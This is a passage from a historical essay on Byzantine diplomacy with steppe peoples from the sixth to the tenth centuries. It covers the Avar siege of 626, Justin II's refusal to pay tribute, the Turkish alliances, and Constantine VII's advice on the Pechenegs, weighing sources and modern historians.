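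The khagan had siege engines and a huge army but could not get through the walls. His men had also failed at Thessalonica, and they had needed three years to take Sirmium. To take Constantinople quickly, he needed the Persians, who were experienced at sieges and were within sight of the city but had no ships. The Slavs in his army had brought dugout canoes. On 3 August, the day after five envoys from the city came to negotiate, he sent the canoes to fetch Persian troops, but the Byzantine fleet kept the Persians from crossing.

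On 7 August, the tenth day, the Avars attacked by land while the Slavs attacked by water in the Golden Horn, the inlet along the city's northern side. The fleet destroyed the Slavs' canoes, and Bonus had to stop the defenders from rushing out after the enemy. Some Slavs escaped by diving and came ashore where the khagan was standing, and he had them killed for losing. He had given the most dangerous part of the attack to people who were there because he had conquered them. Kardaras's *Byzantine-Avar Relations After 626* (2011) describes a struggle between the Avars and their Slav subjects immediately after the attack.

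Food was probably short too. Tens of thousands of men and their horses had to live off suburbs that the Avars had stripped only three years before, and the main force gave up after ten days. None of the accounts gives enough detail to measure the shortage.

Bollók doubts that the khagan ever meant to keep the city. The Avars had not settled in the Balkan towns they captured earlier, and in the chronicle the khagan tells an envoy to find out what the people inside would give him to leave. On this view, the siege was another attempt to get a larger payment. But a khagan who only wanted more money had little reason to bring in Persian troops, who would have expected some or all of the city. He may well have started by bargaining and then decided to try to take it.

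### How Avar power broke up

Heraclius's government neither chased the Avars nor offered them a new treaty. Bollók considers this more damaging than the defeat, because without Byzantine payments the khagan had nothing to hand out. Zapolska finds from the coin evidence that payments to the Avars stopped after 626, and that in the 630s the money went to the Onogurs, a Bulgar people north of the Black Sea.

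This explanation fits the revolts that followed fairly well, but not an earlier one. In 630 or 631 an Avar and a Bulgar fought over who should be khagan. The Bulgar's side lost and fled to Bavaria, where the Frankish king had most of them massacred. But the Slavs of Bohemia and Moravia had rebelled under Samo in 623 or 624, when Heraclius was offering more gold than ever. The promise of Byzantine money had not kept them loyal, so the end of the payments cannot fully explain why the Avars' subjects rebelled. Defeat at Constantinople and the killing of the Slav survivors must have mattered as well.

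It is also unclear how much Constantinople did to break up the khagan's empire. The revolt most likely to have had Byzantine backing is that of Kubrat, the former hostage, who threw off a foreign overlord in the 630s and received presents and the title of patrician from Heraclius. The patriarch Nikephoros, whose history is the only source, says the overlord was the khagan of the Avars, and Bollók accepts this. Kardaras argues that the overlords were the Turks, who had controlled that part of the steppe since about 567. If he is right, Heraclius gained a useful ally east of the Avars but did not take a subject from them. The Franks, rather than the Byzantines, supported Samo.

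The Avars remained in the Carpathian Basin until Charlemagne's armies conquered them in the 790s, but they never besieged Constantinople again. In 634 or 635 the emperor's sister Maria sent the khagan money to ransom her son Stephen, one of the hostages from 623. The khagan was so pleased that he urged a Byzantine official to ransom the others too.

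## Ending the payments, and an alliance with the Turks, 565–628

The reign of Justin II comes closer than any other to showing what happened when the payments stopped. Justin became emperor when his uncle Justinian died in November 565. Within days an Avar embassy came to collect its usual presents, and he sent it away with nothing. Over the next seven years he also refused money to two Arab dynasties and to Persia. By 573 the empire was fighting in the Balkans, in Italy and in the east. Justin fell ill that winter, and his wife and his eventual successor started paying again.

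### Why Justin stopped paying

Justin declared in an early law that he had found the treasury loaded with debts. He nevertheless cut taxes and repaid loans that Justinian had forced people to make, so he had to save money elsewhere. Dagnall points out that foreign payments were convenient to cut, because people who resented Justinian's taxes believed the money simply went to barbarians. Refusing to pay would also make Justin look warlike, which mattered because he had no known military experience and his main rival for the throne was a general. Main (2019) adds in *After Justinian* that Justin owed his throne to the senate, which opposed paying tribute.

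Justin seems to have minded being accused of paying tribute more than he minded the expense. Early in his reign he offered to buy Suania, a disputed district in the Caucasus, from Persia, which Main takes as a sign that he was not short of funds. He was willing to pay once for territory, but not every year for peace. His objection was partly practical, because Persian kings used regular payments as evidence that the Roman emperor was just another subject ruler. A reputation for paying tribute could also lose an emperor allies, and a Persian envoy who later tried to turn the Turks against Constantinople told them that the Romans were Persia's tributaries.

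### The refusals

The Avar envoys argued that they had earned their presents by staying out of Roman territory and destroying the barbarians who used to ravage Thrace. Justin answered that he might choose to give them something for their service, but would never pay them a tax. According to the court poet Corippus, he also mocked them as fugitives who couldn't defend their own land.

Before attacking Justin, the Avars extracted tribute from the Franks in 566 and joined the Lombards against the Gepids, whose king begged Justin for help and got none. In 568 Bayan besieged Sirmium, failed to take it, and offered to leave in return for a small gift. The Roman commander knew that Justin opposed such payments and did not dare make one without his permission. The prefect of Illyricum, however, paid Bayan 800 solidi, about eleven pounds of gold, to leave his territory alone.

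Two Arab dynasties held the desert frontier between the Roman and Persian empires, the Jafnids for Rome and the Nasrids for Persia. Justinian had given gold to both, but his successor, Justin, stopped the payments. When the Persian king, Khosrow I, took up the Nasrids' case in 567, Justin's ambassador replied that no treaty required the payments and that Justin wanted everyone to fear him. Justin himself said it would be laughable for Romans to pay tribute to Arabs, "nomads at that".

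The Nasrids went back to raiding Jafnid land. In 572 the Jafnid king, al-Mundhir, asked Justin for gold to pay for his defences, and Justin responded by ordering his assassination. The plot failed, and al-Mundhir stopped helping the empire for three years.

Persia's claim rested on a treaty of 562, in which Justinian bought a fifty-year peace for 30,000 solidi a year. That was about 417 pounds of gold, or around 0.6 per cent of the revenue estimated for the early sixth century. He had paid the first seven years in advance, so Justin did not have to decide immediately whether to keep paying. Payment for the next three years fell due in 568 or 569, and historians do not know whether Justin made it. In 572 a Persian ambassador came to collect the first of the annual payments. Justin told him that a friendship bought with money was shameful and servile, and boasted that he would destroy Khosrow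 and choose Persia's next king himself.

### War on three fronts

Justin attacked first in the east. In 572 his cousin Marcian sent 3,000 men to plunder the Persian border district of Arzanene, and in the spring of 573 he besieged Nisibis, a city the Romans had surrendered to Persia two centuries earlier. The siege lasted about ten days. An order dismissing Marcian arrived at about the same time as Khosrow's relief army, and the Romans fled, abandoning their siege engines.

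Khosrow took the engines to Dara, the main Roman fortress in Mesopotamia, which the Romans believed nobody could capture. He cut off its water and took it in November 573 after a siege of about six months. Main attributes the speed of his advance partly to al-Mundhir, whose men would normally have guarded the southern approach. A second Persian army plundered Syria and burned the city of Apamea.

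Meanwhile the Lombards, who had left the Danube in 568, were conquering northern Italy. In 573 or 574 the Avars crossed the Danube and defeated the general Tiberius. Several writers report that Justin went mad when he heard that Dara had fallen. John of Ephesus, who disliked Justin, describes attendants pulling him round the palace in a wagon while organ music played to soothe him.

### Sophia and Tiberius pay again

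The empress Sophia received the next Persian embassy alone. She sent a palace doctor, Zacharias, to Khosrow with 45,000 solidi, which bought a one-year truce but left Dara in Persian hands. The sum was one and a half times the yearly payment under the treaty Justin had broken. Tiberius, whom Justin appointed Caesar, or junior emperor, at the end of 574, then obtained a three-year truce for 30,000 solidi a year, the same sum Justin had refused to pay. This truce did not cover Armenia, where the fighting continued.

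In the same winter the Avars got their first treaty for a fixed annual sum, 80,000 solidi. Tiberius also sent 3,000 pounds of gold to Italy to win over Lombard chiefs, and he persuaded the Franks to attack the Lombards. Justinian had often used the Franks against the Goths in the same way.

Dagnall considers Sophia's truce deliberate, because it fitted a general return to Justinian's methods, though some historians have called it an act of desperation. He also doubts that Sophia had ever shared her husband's views. The truce gave the government time. In 576 the Persian negotiator dropped the demand for yearly payments and agreed that peace should be on equal terms, but the talks produced no lasting settlement and war resumed in Mesopotamia in 578. On the Danube, Menander describes Bayan as friendly from the start of Tiberius's rule. Bayan's friendliness lasted until 579, when he began his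 second siege of Sirmium.

### How far the refusals caused the wars

Dagnall argues that Justin inherited a stable empire and led it into war to win short-term popularity at home. The sequence of events supports this, but other things were changing at the same time.

The Avars had been asking for land, and secretly planning to seize it, about three years before Justin became emperor. They were also still afraid of the Turks. Bollók points out that Justinian had been dealing with a useful, distant ally, whereas Justin faced a people on the Danube whose demands threatened Roman territory. Menander blamed the end of the payments for Bayan's attack on the Gepids. But the Lombard king had offered Bayan generous terms, and Bayan might well have accepted them even if Justin had kept paying him. Bayan's offer at Sirmium is better evidence that gold could still have bought something, although he had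 just failed to take the city and may have wanted a dignified way to leave.

Justin refused to pay Persia and was also planning a war against it. He had secretly promised to support Christians in the Persian part of Armenia, who had risen against Khosrow, and he was negotiating with the Turks. Menander nevertheless thought that Khosrow saw the money as a symbol of peace and might have compromised over Armenia if Justin had kept paying. If so, 30,000 solidi a year would have been a low price for avoiding a war.

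The Arab cases don't isolate the effect of ending payments either. Justinian had apparently already refused money to the reigning Nasrid king, so that quarrel began before Justin's reign. Al-Mundhir had reason to resent the attempt on his life as well as the unpaid gold.

Main adds that by the time Justin cut off the gold that Avar leaders had come to rely on, the Avars were strong enough to take what they wanted. Ending the payments could not return them to their position in 558, so it was more dangerous for Justin than never paying them would have been for Justinian.

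### An ally behind Persia

Justin's confidence in 572 owed a good deal to the Turks. Since 552 they had built an empire from Mongolia towards the Caspian Sea, and in about 560 they had joined the Persians in destroying the Hephthalites, who lived between them. The Turks and Persians now shared a frontier, and they soon quarrelled. The Turks' new subjects included the Sogdians, merchants from the country around Samarkand, who wanted to sell silk in Persia. According to Menander, Khosrow bought the first embassy's silk and burned it in front of the envoys, and he had most of the second embassy poisoned. Main warns that this story probably came from the Turks, who may have wanted an excuse to break with Persia.

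A Sogdian named Maniakh then led a Turkish embassy to Constantinople, arriving in late 568 or early 569. According to Menander's report of the audience, in the Austrian Academy of Sciences database, Justin asked who ruled the Turks, what they had done to the Hephthalites, and how many Avars had escaped from the Turks. The envoys told him about 20,000 had. They proposed an alliance for attack and defence, and offered to crush the empire's enemies in their part of the world.

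This suited Justin well, because the Turks were asking for an alliance and trade rather than an annual payment. He sent an officer named Zemarchus back with them. While Zemarchus was at the Turkish court, a Persian envoy tried and failed to talk the Turks out of fighting. The Persians then failed to ambush Zemarchus on his way home. He returned with another Turkish envoy in 571. Menander and other writers thought that the prospect of this alliance, more than anything else, encouraged Justin to challenge Persia.

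Main reconstructs a plan in which the Romans would invade Mesopotamia while the Turks attacked Persia from the far north-east, the Armenians rebelled in between, and the Jafnids held the south. Each part depended on the others to keep Khosrow busy. But he contained most of the Armenian revolt by the autumn of 572, the Romans failed at Nisibis, and Justin had driven away the Jafnids himself. Success in the west probably allowed Khosrow to move troops east against the Turks, though no source describes his campaign there.

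Dagnall attributes the strategy to dogma, but Main considers it sensible and thinks it failed partly through bad luck. It was certainly more coherent than its critics allowed, since a weakened Persia might have had to accept peace without payment. But it required two armies at opposite ends of the Persian empire to act together when an exchange of embassies took about two years. Bad luck also doesn't explain Byzantium's attempt to murder its only nearby ally.

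### The reception of Valentinus

In 576 Tiberius sent an embassy to renew the alliance. Its leader, Valentinus, may have been the envoy of the same name who had hired the Avars for Justinian in 558. According to Menander, he took with him 106 Turks who had come to Constantinople with various missions and had lived there for a long time.

He found a new ruler, Turxanthus, who was furious. Turxanthus said the emperor had spoken to him of friendship while making a treaty with the Avars, "our slaves" who had run away from their masters. In Menander's version of the speech, he promised to trample the Avars like ants under his horses' hooves. He also accused the Romans of always bringing his envoys through the Caucasus and claiming there was no other road, so that the mountains would discourage him from invading. But he said he knew exactly where the Dnieper and the Danube flowed, and how the Avars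 had got into Roman territory. *Ten Tongues and One Lie* (Melvin, 2021), a thesis on relations between the two powers, takes its title from his taunt about the Romans.

While Valentinus was still with the Turks, they took the city of Bosporus (now Kerch) in the Crimea. Menander writes that Turxanthus detained the envoys, mocked and mistreated them, and then let them go. Bollók notes that the force at Bosporus included Utigurs, whose former king Sandilch had fought for Justinian. Three years later the Turks were camped outside Cherson, another Roman city in the Crimea.

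Main suspects that the Avar treaty was a pretext, and that the Turks had already made peace with Persia. This is plausible, since an attack on Bosporus would have taken some preparation. But the Turks' complaint was true, which made it a better pretext. Tiberius was paying 80,000 solidi a year to the Avars, whom the Turks regarded as their property. He had also bought truces with Persia, which the Turks had joined the war to fight, and this left Khosrow freer to deal with the Turks. More than a hundred Turks lived in Constantinople, so Tiberius had little chance of keeping any of this secret.

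Tiberius seems to have had little choice but to pay the Avars. They had just beaten him and could reach Thrace in days, while the Turks were too far away to protect it. As in Justinian's dealings with Sandilch, the gold went to whoever could do more harm, and the distant partner took offence. Justinian soothed Sandilch with presents because the Utigurs could not easily retaliate, but the Turks could, and Tiberius lost both their alliance and a city.

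The Turks' anger at the Avars was still of some use to the emperor. Bollók thinks the Avars still felt threatened by the Turks in the early 580s, even after moving to the Carpathian Basin. But Bayan still took Sirmium, and the emperor could no longer call on the Turks to attack him.

### Heraclius and the Turks, 626–628

According to Novoscriptorium's *Eastern Roman (‘Byzantine’) Empire and the Western Türks during the 6th century* (2020), the two powers probably resumed relations in 584, and did so again in the 620s. By then Persia had overrun Syria, Palestine and Egypt, and the emperor Heraclius needed an ally far more than Justin had.

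In 627 a Turkish army broke through the Caspian Gates, the pass between the Caucasus and the Caspian Sea, into what are now Dagestan and Azerbaijan. The Caucasian historian Movses Daskhurantsi calls the invaders Khazars and describes them slaughtering men, women and children. Melvin accepts that they may have been Khazars, but thinks they belonged to the Western Turkish empire and were acting on the orders of its khagan, Tong Yabghu, under a plan agreed with Heraclius. The patriarch Nikephoros reports that Heraclius offered the Turkish commander his daughter Eudokia in marriage. Justin would probably have thought such an offer far beneath an emperor.

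This time the allies could fight side by side, because Heraclius had taken his own army to the Caucasus and the Turks joined him there instead of attacking from the far side of Persia. Khosrow II, the grandson of Justin's enemy, therefore could not defeat one partner before the other arrived. Persian troops were also spread much more thinly than in 573, across provinces from the Nile to the Bosporus.

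The Avars were also no longer a source of conflict between Byzantium and the Turks. They had besieged Constantinople in 626 and lost, and payments to them had stopped. Heraclius had been as willing as Tiberius to pay the Avars, the Turks' runaway subjects, and had offered them 200,000 solidi a year in 623. The Avar khagan's attack freed him from that commitment just before a Turkish ruler could hold it against him.

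Melvin credits the invasion with reversing the war. The Turks deserve much of the credit, but most had gone home before Heraclius won the decisive battle near Nineveh in December 627. Khosrow's own nobles overthrew him two months later, and Persia gave back the lost provinces. The alliance was never tested by a long peace, or by a second treaty with somebody the Turks hated, because the Western Turks fell into civil war in about 630. The Arabs invaded Syria a few years later.

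## Bulgaria, the Magyars, the Pechenegs and the handbook of Constantine VII, 894–950

In about 680 one of Kubrat's sons led his followers across the Danube, and the state they founded there, Bulgaria, became the empire's most dangerous neighbour in Europe. By the 890s it was Christian, and its frontier lay a few days' march from Constantinople. Symeon, who ruled it from 893, had studied in Constantinople and knew how Byzantine diplomacy worked. Leo VI tried to beat him with horsemen hired from the steppe, and in 917 the government of Leo's young son, Constantine VII, tried again. Both attempts failed, but the handbook of foreign policy that Constantine compiled for his son in about 950 begins by recommending an alliance of the same kind.

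### Leo hires the Magyars, and Symeon hires the Pechenegs

The war began over customs duties. According to tenth-century Byzantine chroniclers, friends of Leo's chief minister moved the market for Bulgarian goods from Constantinople to Thessalonica and raised the duties there. Leo ignored Symeon's complaints, so in 894 Symeon invaded and beat the troops Leo could spare while his main armies were fighting the Arabs.

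Leo turned to the Magyars, who then lived on the grassland north-west of the Black Sea. His envoy gave their leaders presents, and in 895 the imperial fleet carried their army across the Danube. Constantine Porphyrogenitus, in *De administrando imperio* (English translation, 1949), writes that the Magyars defeated Symeon completely, rode as far as his capital, Preslav, and trapped him in a fortress. Leo wrote in his military manual that Providence had sent the Magyars, with help from his fleet, so that Christian Romans would not have to shed the blood of Christian Bulgarians.

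Symeon asked for peace, and Leo withdrew. According to Constantine, this left Symeon free to deal with the Magyars. He agreed on a joint attack with the Pechenegs, who lived beyond the Magyars. The allies struck while the Magyar warriors were away on a campaign, killed the warriors' families and drove off the guards. The warriors came back to an empty country and moved west into the Carpathian Basin, the Avars' old home.

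Constantine mentions no Byzantine attempt to help the Magyars. Leo had made peace with Symeon as soon as it suited him, much as Tiberius bought truces with Persia while the Turks were still at war with it, and his allies suffered as a result. In 896 Symeon beat a Byzantine army at Bulgarophygon in Thrace, and Leo agreed to pay him every year.

Symeon's choice of ally was better than Leo's. The Magyars could plunder Bulgaria but had to leave their own families within reach of the Pechenegs, who needed land and could take it from them. Symeon may only have encouraged a move that was coming anyway. Elsewhere in the handbook, Constantine says that the Uzes and the Khazars had driven the Pechenegs from their country near the Volga, and that the Pechenegs wandered in search of somewhere to live until they took the Magyars' land. He doesn't mention Symeon there. Paroń notes that the handbook contains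 repetitions and conflicting dates, probably because Constantine wrote it in two stages and never edited it carefully.

### The army that went home in 917

Symeon was at war with the empire again by 917, when Constantine was a boy and his mother, Zoe, ruled for him. John Bogas, the governor of Cherson in the Crimea, had offered to bring in the Pechenegs in exchange for the rank of patrician. He bought their agreement and led a force to the Danube, where the admiral Romanos Lekapenos was waiting to ferry it across. Zoe had made peace with the Arabs and moved the eastern armies to Thrace, so that Symeon would have to fight on two fronts.

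According to the chroniclers, Bogas and Romanos quarrelled at the river, and the Pechenegs saw this and went home. On 20 August Symeon destroyed the Byzantine army near the river Achelous, close to the Black Sea coast.

The quarrel may not have been the only reason. The Pechenegs had already received presents, and Symeon had been making them offers too. The patriarch Nicholas complained in a letter to Symeon about these Bulgarian approaches. A chief with gifts from one side and offers from the other had little to gain from a battle. Whatever the cause, the plan depended on two commanders, one who had paid for the allies and one who had the boats, and neither could make the other cooperate.

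Romanos survived the scandal and made himself emperor in 920. He married his daughter to Constantine and kept him out of power for twenty-four years.

### A handbook from the files

Constantine spent much of that time reading. According to R. J. H. Jenkins, who translated the handbook, once Constantine was in power he had officials search the files of the foreign ministry and the treasury, and they also questioned ambassadors about their countries. Most of the book consists of reports that Constantine arranged but did not rewrite. Apart from the preface and some linking passages, Jenkins attributes only one continuous piece of writing to him with certainty, the advice in chapter 13 on refusing requests.

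Constantine begins with the Pechenegs, telling his son that keeping peace with them is always greatly to the emperor's advantage. He gives his reasons in the next few chapters. The Rus bought horses, cattle and sheep from the Pechenegs. He claims that Rus had none of these animals, which must be an exaggeration. More importantly, Rus warriors could not go abroad without leaving their homes open to a Pecheneg raid, and the same was true of the Magyars. The Pechenegs had defeated the Bulgarians several times and lived half a day's journey from them.

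An emperor who kept the Pechenegs friendly could hold back three other peoples. Constantine argues that this would also save money, because the Rus and the Magyars would not dare to demand "large and inflated sums" for peace while the emperor could send the Pechenegs against them. Justinian had paid the Utigurs to attack the Kutrigurs, but Constantine hoped that his allies would rarely need to attack anyone.

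The table sets out who could threaten whom, according to the handbook.

| People | Who could attack them | What made the threat serious |
|---|---|---|
| Rus | Pechenegs | They had to pass the Dnieper rapids and leave their homes undefended |
| Magyars | Pechenegs | They remembered their earlier defeats |
| Bulgarians | Pechenegs | They lived very close and had often lost to them |
| Khazars | Uzes, Alans and "black" Bulgars | The districts that fed them bordered on the Alans' country |
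| Pechenegs | Uzes | Constantine gives no explanation |

The black Bulgars were a branch of the Bulgars who had stayed in the east. Constantine says most about the Alans. Nine districts beside the Alans' country supplied all of the Khazars' food and wealth, so an Alan raid could cause a famine. The Alans could also ambush Khazars on the road to Cherson. The Khazars were too weak to fight the Alans and attack the Crimea at the same time, so friendship with the Alan ruler protected the Byzantine cities there.

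The weak point is the last row, the Uzes' ability to attack the Pechenegs, which Constantine covers in a single sentence at the end of a chapter about something else. Another of his stories suggests that few others were willing to try. A cleric named Gabriel brought the Magyars an order from the emperor to expel the Pechenegs and move back into their old country. The Magyar chiefs shouted together that they could not fight the Pechenegs, who had a large country and many people and were "the devil's brats". They told Gabriel never to suggest it again.

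Constantine tells this story to show how useful the Pechenegs were. It also means that if they turned against the emperor, he had no obvious neighbour to hire against them. This mattered less for the time being. Prasad points out in *Diplomacy and foreign policy in the personal reign of Constantine VII Porphyrogennetos* that the Pechenegs had no ships and so could not attack Byzantium itself. By land they would have had to cross Bulgaria first, so they could raid Cherson but could not easily reach Thrace.

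### The Dnieper rapids

The longest of the early chapters follows the Rus down the Dnieper to Constantinople. In winter their Slav subjects cut boat hulls in the forests, and in spring they floated them to Kiev, where the Rus bought them and fitted them with oars. The fleet left in June and after a few days reached seven rapids, where the water broke over rocks with a terrifying noise.

At the first rapid, which was no wider than a polo ground, most of the crew got out and walked. The others undressed and felt for rocks with their bare feet, while men with poles pushed the boats along close to the bank. At the fourth and largest rapid, everyone had to land. Some of the men stood guard against the Pechenegs. The rest led the slaves they planned to sell overland in chains for six miles, and dragged the boats past the rapid or carried them on their shoulders. Beyond the last rapid was a ford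 about as wide as Constantinople's Hippodrome and within bowshot of the high ground above it. The Pechenegs usually attacked there.

Constantine writes that even after the boats reached the sea, Pechenegs kept pace with them along the shore as far as the mouth of the Danube. If a storm drove one boat aground, all the others landed to defend it.

Men carrying a boat can't fight, so a small force of horsemen at the rapids could do damage that would have required a fleet on the Black Sea. This gave the emperor a cheap way to put pressure on a people his own army could not reach. But the Pechenegs held the rapids and had their own reasons for letting people through. They sold animals to the Rus and traded with Cherson, so they would have lost trade by closing the river altogether. Constantine also assumes in his account that the merchants got through in most years. The rapids exposed the Rus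 to attack and delay, but a large enough party with good sentries could pass them.

### The yearly embassy

Constantine wrote that the emperor should send the Pechenegs an envoy with presents each year and bring back hostages and a Pecheneg envoy. On one route, the imperial envoy landed at Cherson and asked the Pechenegs for hostages and an escort. He left the hostages under guard in the city and rode inland with the escort, so that the Pechenegs would lose their own people if they harmed him.

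The hostages then wanted presents for themselves and their wives, and the escort wanted payment for its trouble and for the wear on its horses. When the envoy arrived, the Pechenegs asked for the emperor's gifts, and once the men had theirs, they asked for gifts for their wives and parents. The men who took him back to Cherson charged again for themselves and their horses.

The other route was by warship to the rivers between the Danube and the Dnieper. The envoy stayed on board with the goods and sent a messenger to find the nearest Pechenegs. When they came down to the shore, the two sides exchanged hostages and agreed on terms. The envoy handed over the presents only after the Pechenegs had sworn to the terms according to their own customs. The terms obliged them to serve the emperor wherever he called on them, whether against the Rus, the Bulgarians or the Magyars.

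The procedure shows how little the two sides trusted each other. The envoy held back the gifts until the Pechenegs had sworn, so they could not take the goods and refuse the terms. Only the hostages and the prospect of next year's presents gave him any hold over what they did months later. Bogas, too, had been unable to keep the Pechenegs at the Danube after bringing them there.

Cherson was also useful between embassies. Constantine reports that Pechenegs who lived nearby ran errands for its citizens and for the emperor in Rus, Khazaria and the Caucasus. Each Pecheneg made his own contract and took his pay in purple cloth, silk, ribbons, gold brocade, pepper or scarlet leather. Constantine adds that they were free men and never worked without pay.

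### Eight provinces and no khagan

Anyone who wanted to hire the Pechenegs had to decide which ones. In a later chapter Constantine divides them into eight provinces, each under a great prince, and names no ruler over all eight. The provinces were divided in turn into forty districts under lesser princes. Four provinces lay east of the Dnieper and faced the Khazars, the Alans and Cherson. Of the four to the west, one bordered on Bulgaria, one on the Magyars, one on Rus, and one on Slavs who paid tribute to Rus.

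This made them easy to buy. An emperor who wanted to threaten Bulgaria had to pay only the people next to it, not those beyond the Dnieper. If one prince asked too much or had already taken Symeon's money, the emperor could approach another. The arrangement also made it less likely that a ruler like Bayan would emerge, because eight princes with separate followings could each use their share of the gold to stay independent.

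The Pechenegs were hard to bind to an agreement because no prince could commit them all. A prince who swore an oath on the shore near the Danube had no power over the people who lived around Cherson, and Procopius's complaint that paying one chief did nothing to restrain the next applied here too. Succession made this harder. According to Constantine, a prince's rank passed to a cousin or a cousin's son, not to a son or a brother, so that one branch of the family could not keep it. An emperor might spend ten years winning over a prince and his sons and then find that the next prince came from a branch that had received few of the presents. Constantinople could never buy a lasting agreement with the Pechenegs as a whole, which helps explain the annual visits and the constant exchange of hostages.

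Constantine's division of the Pechenegs into eight provinces may be neater than the reality. *Pechenegs in the Imperial Space of Byzantium* (Konovalova 2023) finds that he had deep knowledge of Pecheneg society but explained it in terms of Byzantine political tradition. His Greek word for the provinces, *themata*, was the name for the empire's own military provinces. A Pecheneg might instead have described shifting groups of families and their pastures.

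### What the emperor would not sell

Constantine expected northern peoples to ask for more than silk. In chapter 13 he gives his son speeches for refusing them crowns and imperial robes, marriages into the imperial family, and Greek fire, the burning liquid that Byzantine ships shot at enemies through tubes.

An emperor who received a request for a crown should say that an angel had brought the crowns to Constantine the Great, the first Christian emperor. They hung above the altar in the church of Hagia Sophia, and an inscription there cursed anyone who gave them away. An emperor named Leo had once put one on without permission, and a carbuncle broke out on his forehead and killed him. (Constantine gives this Leo a Khazar wife. He means Leo IV, whose mother was the Khazar.)

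According to the handbook, Greek fire had also come from the angel, and a general who once took a bribe to pass some of it to foreigners was burned up by fire from heaven as he was about to enter a church. Constantine VII also wrote that Constantine the Great had forbidden emperors to marry into any foreign people except the Franks. The exception suited Constantine VII, whose son had married a daughter of the Frankish king of Italy in 944.

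A well-informed foreigner could easily answer this last speech by pointing out that Romanos Lekapenos had given his granddaughter in marriage to Peter of Bulgaria, Symeon's son, after Byzantium and Bulgaria made peace in 927. Constantine suggests that his son reply that Romanos was a common, illiterate man who knew nothing of Roman customs. He doesn't prepare his son for the example of Heraclius, who offered his daughter to a Turkish commander.

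Constantine calls these speeches plausible and clever excuses, so he can hardly have believed every word. They were useful because an emperor who claims he isn't allowed to sell something is harder to bargain with than one who doesn't want to. The three refusals also had a practical purpose, since a crown or an imperial bride would have given a chief a lasting claim to equality with the emperor, and Greek fire would have given him the weapon that protected Constantinople from attack by sea. Silk wears out and gold gets spent, so a chief who received them would need more the next year. Justinian's officials had set a similar limit when they confiscated the Avar envoys' weapons.

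### Igor hires the Pechenegs

Constantine's theory faced a serious test in 941, shortly before he took power, when Igor, the ruler of Kiev, sailed down the Dnieper and attacked the coast around Constantinople. There is no record of the Pechenegs doing anything to stop him. The Byzantines destroyed much of his fleet with Greek fire.

The *Primary Chronicle*, which monks in Kiev compiled in the early twelfth century, describes a second expedition in 944. This time Igor hired Pechenegs himself and took hostages to ensure their loyalty. He set out with ships and horsemen. The people of Cherson warned Romanos about the ships, and the Bulgarians sent word that the Pechenegs were coming too. Romanos offered Igor more tribute than an earlier Rus ruler had received, and sent the Pechenegs silks and a large amount of gold.

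Igor had reached the Danube. His followers advised him to accept the gold, since they could have it without fighting and nobody could tell who would win a battle. He took the payment, told the Pechenegs to plunder Bulgaria and went home.

If this is what happened, Constantine was right that the Rus needed peace with the Pechenegs before they could safely attack. But the comforting conclusion he drew from this did not follow, because Igor could buy that peace as easily as the emperor could, using the same presents and hostages as Byzantine envoys. Constantine had also expected friendship with the Pechenegs to keep down the price of peace with the Rus, but in 944 Romanos had to pay both. The Pechenegs gained the most. They received a fee from Igor, gold from Romanos and whatever they could take from Bulgaria, which had been at peace with the empire for seventeen years and had just done it a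 favour.

The story may be partly invented, since no surviving Byzantine history mentions the expedition and a chronicler in Kiev had reason to follow the disaster of 941 with a success. But the *Chronicle* preserves the text of a treaty that the two sides made soon afterwards, so they certainly negotiated. Even if the monks invented the details, they found it natural that a Rus prince would hire Pechenegs, and Symeon had hired them fifty years earlier.

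The Magyars are another difficulty for the theory. They raided Thrace in 934 and 943, although fear of the Pechenegs should have kept them at home. The Arab writer al-Masʿudi, in what is probably an account of the 934 raid, describes Pechenegs fighting on the Magyars' side. Constantine writes that the Pechenegs had not attacked the Magyars since driving them out in the 890s. By 950 few Magyars could have remembered that war.

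### Practice or aspiration

Frankopan, in *Some Notes on Byzantine Foreign Policy in the 9th-11th Centuries*, doubts that the empire had a steppe policy of the kind Constantine describes. He finds the early chapters short, simple and rather too neat, and suspects that they reflect how the Byzantines liked to see themselves, as clever managers of a distant region, more than what they did there. Apart from the war of the 890s, in which the decisive alliance was Symeon's, he finds hardly any case of an emperor successfully setting the Pechenegs on anyone. He is unsure whether Constantinople had much to do even with the killing of Sviatoslav, Igor's son, at the rapids in the early 970s. He also doubts that an envoy could have paid all the tribal leaders, or that they would have done as he asked if he had.

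Two of Frankopan's arguments are weaker than his others. He questions whether ribbons, pepper and leather could have bought large-scale support, but those goods appear in the chapter on Cherson, as wages for individual Pechenegs who ran errands. Constantine never lists what the emperor sent to the princes, and it may have been worth far more. Frankopan also sees a contradiction between the preface, where Constantine promises to explain how to fight foreign peoples, and the chapters that follow, which recommend gifts. But Constantine promises to explain "by what other nation" the emperor can fight each of them, and he does so in those chapters.

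The Pechenegs' absence when the Rus attacked in 941 is harder to explain. Constantine claims only that the Rus could not attack while the emperor was at peace with the Pechenegs, so he could have answered that Romanos must have neglected them. He could have said the same after any attack, which makes his theory almost impossible to disprove. But if fear of the Pechenegs ever kept a Rus prince at home, nobody in Constantinople would have known to record it.

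The chapters on the embassy are easier to believe than those on strategy. They describe an envoy paying extra for tired horses and waiting on his ship because he didn't dare to go ashore with the presents, which nobody trying to flatter the empire would have invented. These details probably came from the reports of men who had made the journey. The claim that one friendship could restrain three peoples looks more like a conclusion someone in the capital drew from such reports. Events between 894 and 944 gave it little support, and in these chapters Constantine mentions neither Bogas's failure nor Igor's success in hiring Pechenegs.

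His own government also worked with peoples other than the Pechenegs. Prasad describes its policy towards the Magyars as accommodation. It offered baptism and titles to the leaders of the Magyars and the Rus, tried to create a group among them that favoured the empire, and recruited cavalry from both peoples for its wars in the east. Constantine mentions that Boultzous, the third-ranking chief of the Magyars, had recently come to Constantinople as a "friend" with a great-grandson of the first Magyar prince. Constantine used the visit to record the family tree of the Magyar rulers.

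Skylitzes describes two such friendships. The Magyar chief Boultzous accepted baptism, with Constantine as his godfather, and went home a patrician with a great deal of money. He kept raiding the empire until he also raided Germany, where King Otto I captured and executed him. Another chief, Gylas, received the same honours soon after Boultzous and took a bishop home with him. Gylas kept the peace and ransomed Christian prisoners.

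## A Rus prince hired against Bulgaria, 967–972

Constantine VII advised his son to use the Pechenegs against both the Rus and the Bulgarians. Less than twenty years later, the emperor Nikephoros II hired the Rus against the Bulgarians instead. The Rus prince, Sviatoslav, conquered much of Bulgaria and refused to leave, and Nikephoros's successor, John I, had to drive him out. The main witness is Leo the Deacon, who was a student in Constantinople when the affair began. Talbot and Sullivan translate his account in *The History of Leo the Deacon* (2005), and their notes compare it with that of Skylitzes, who wrote about a century later.

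### What Nikephoros wanted

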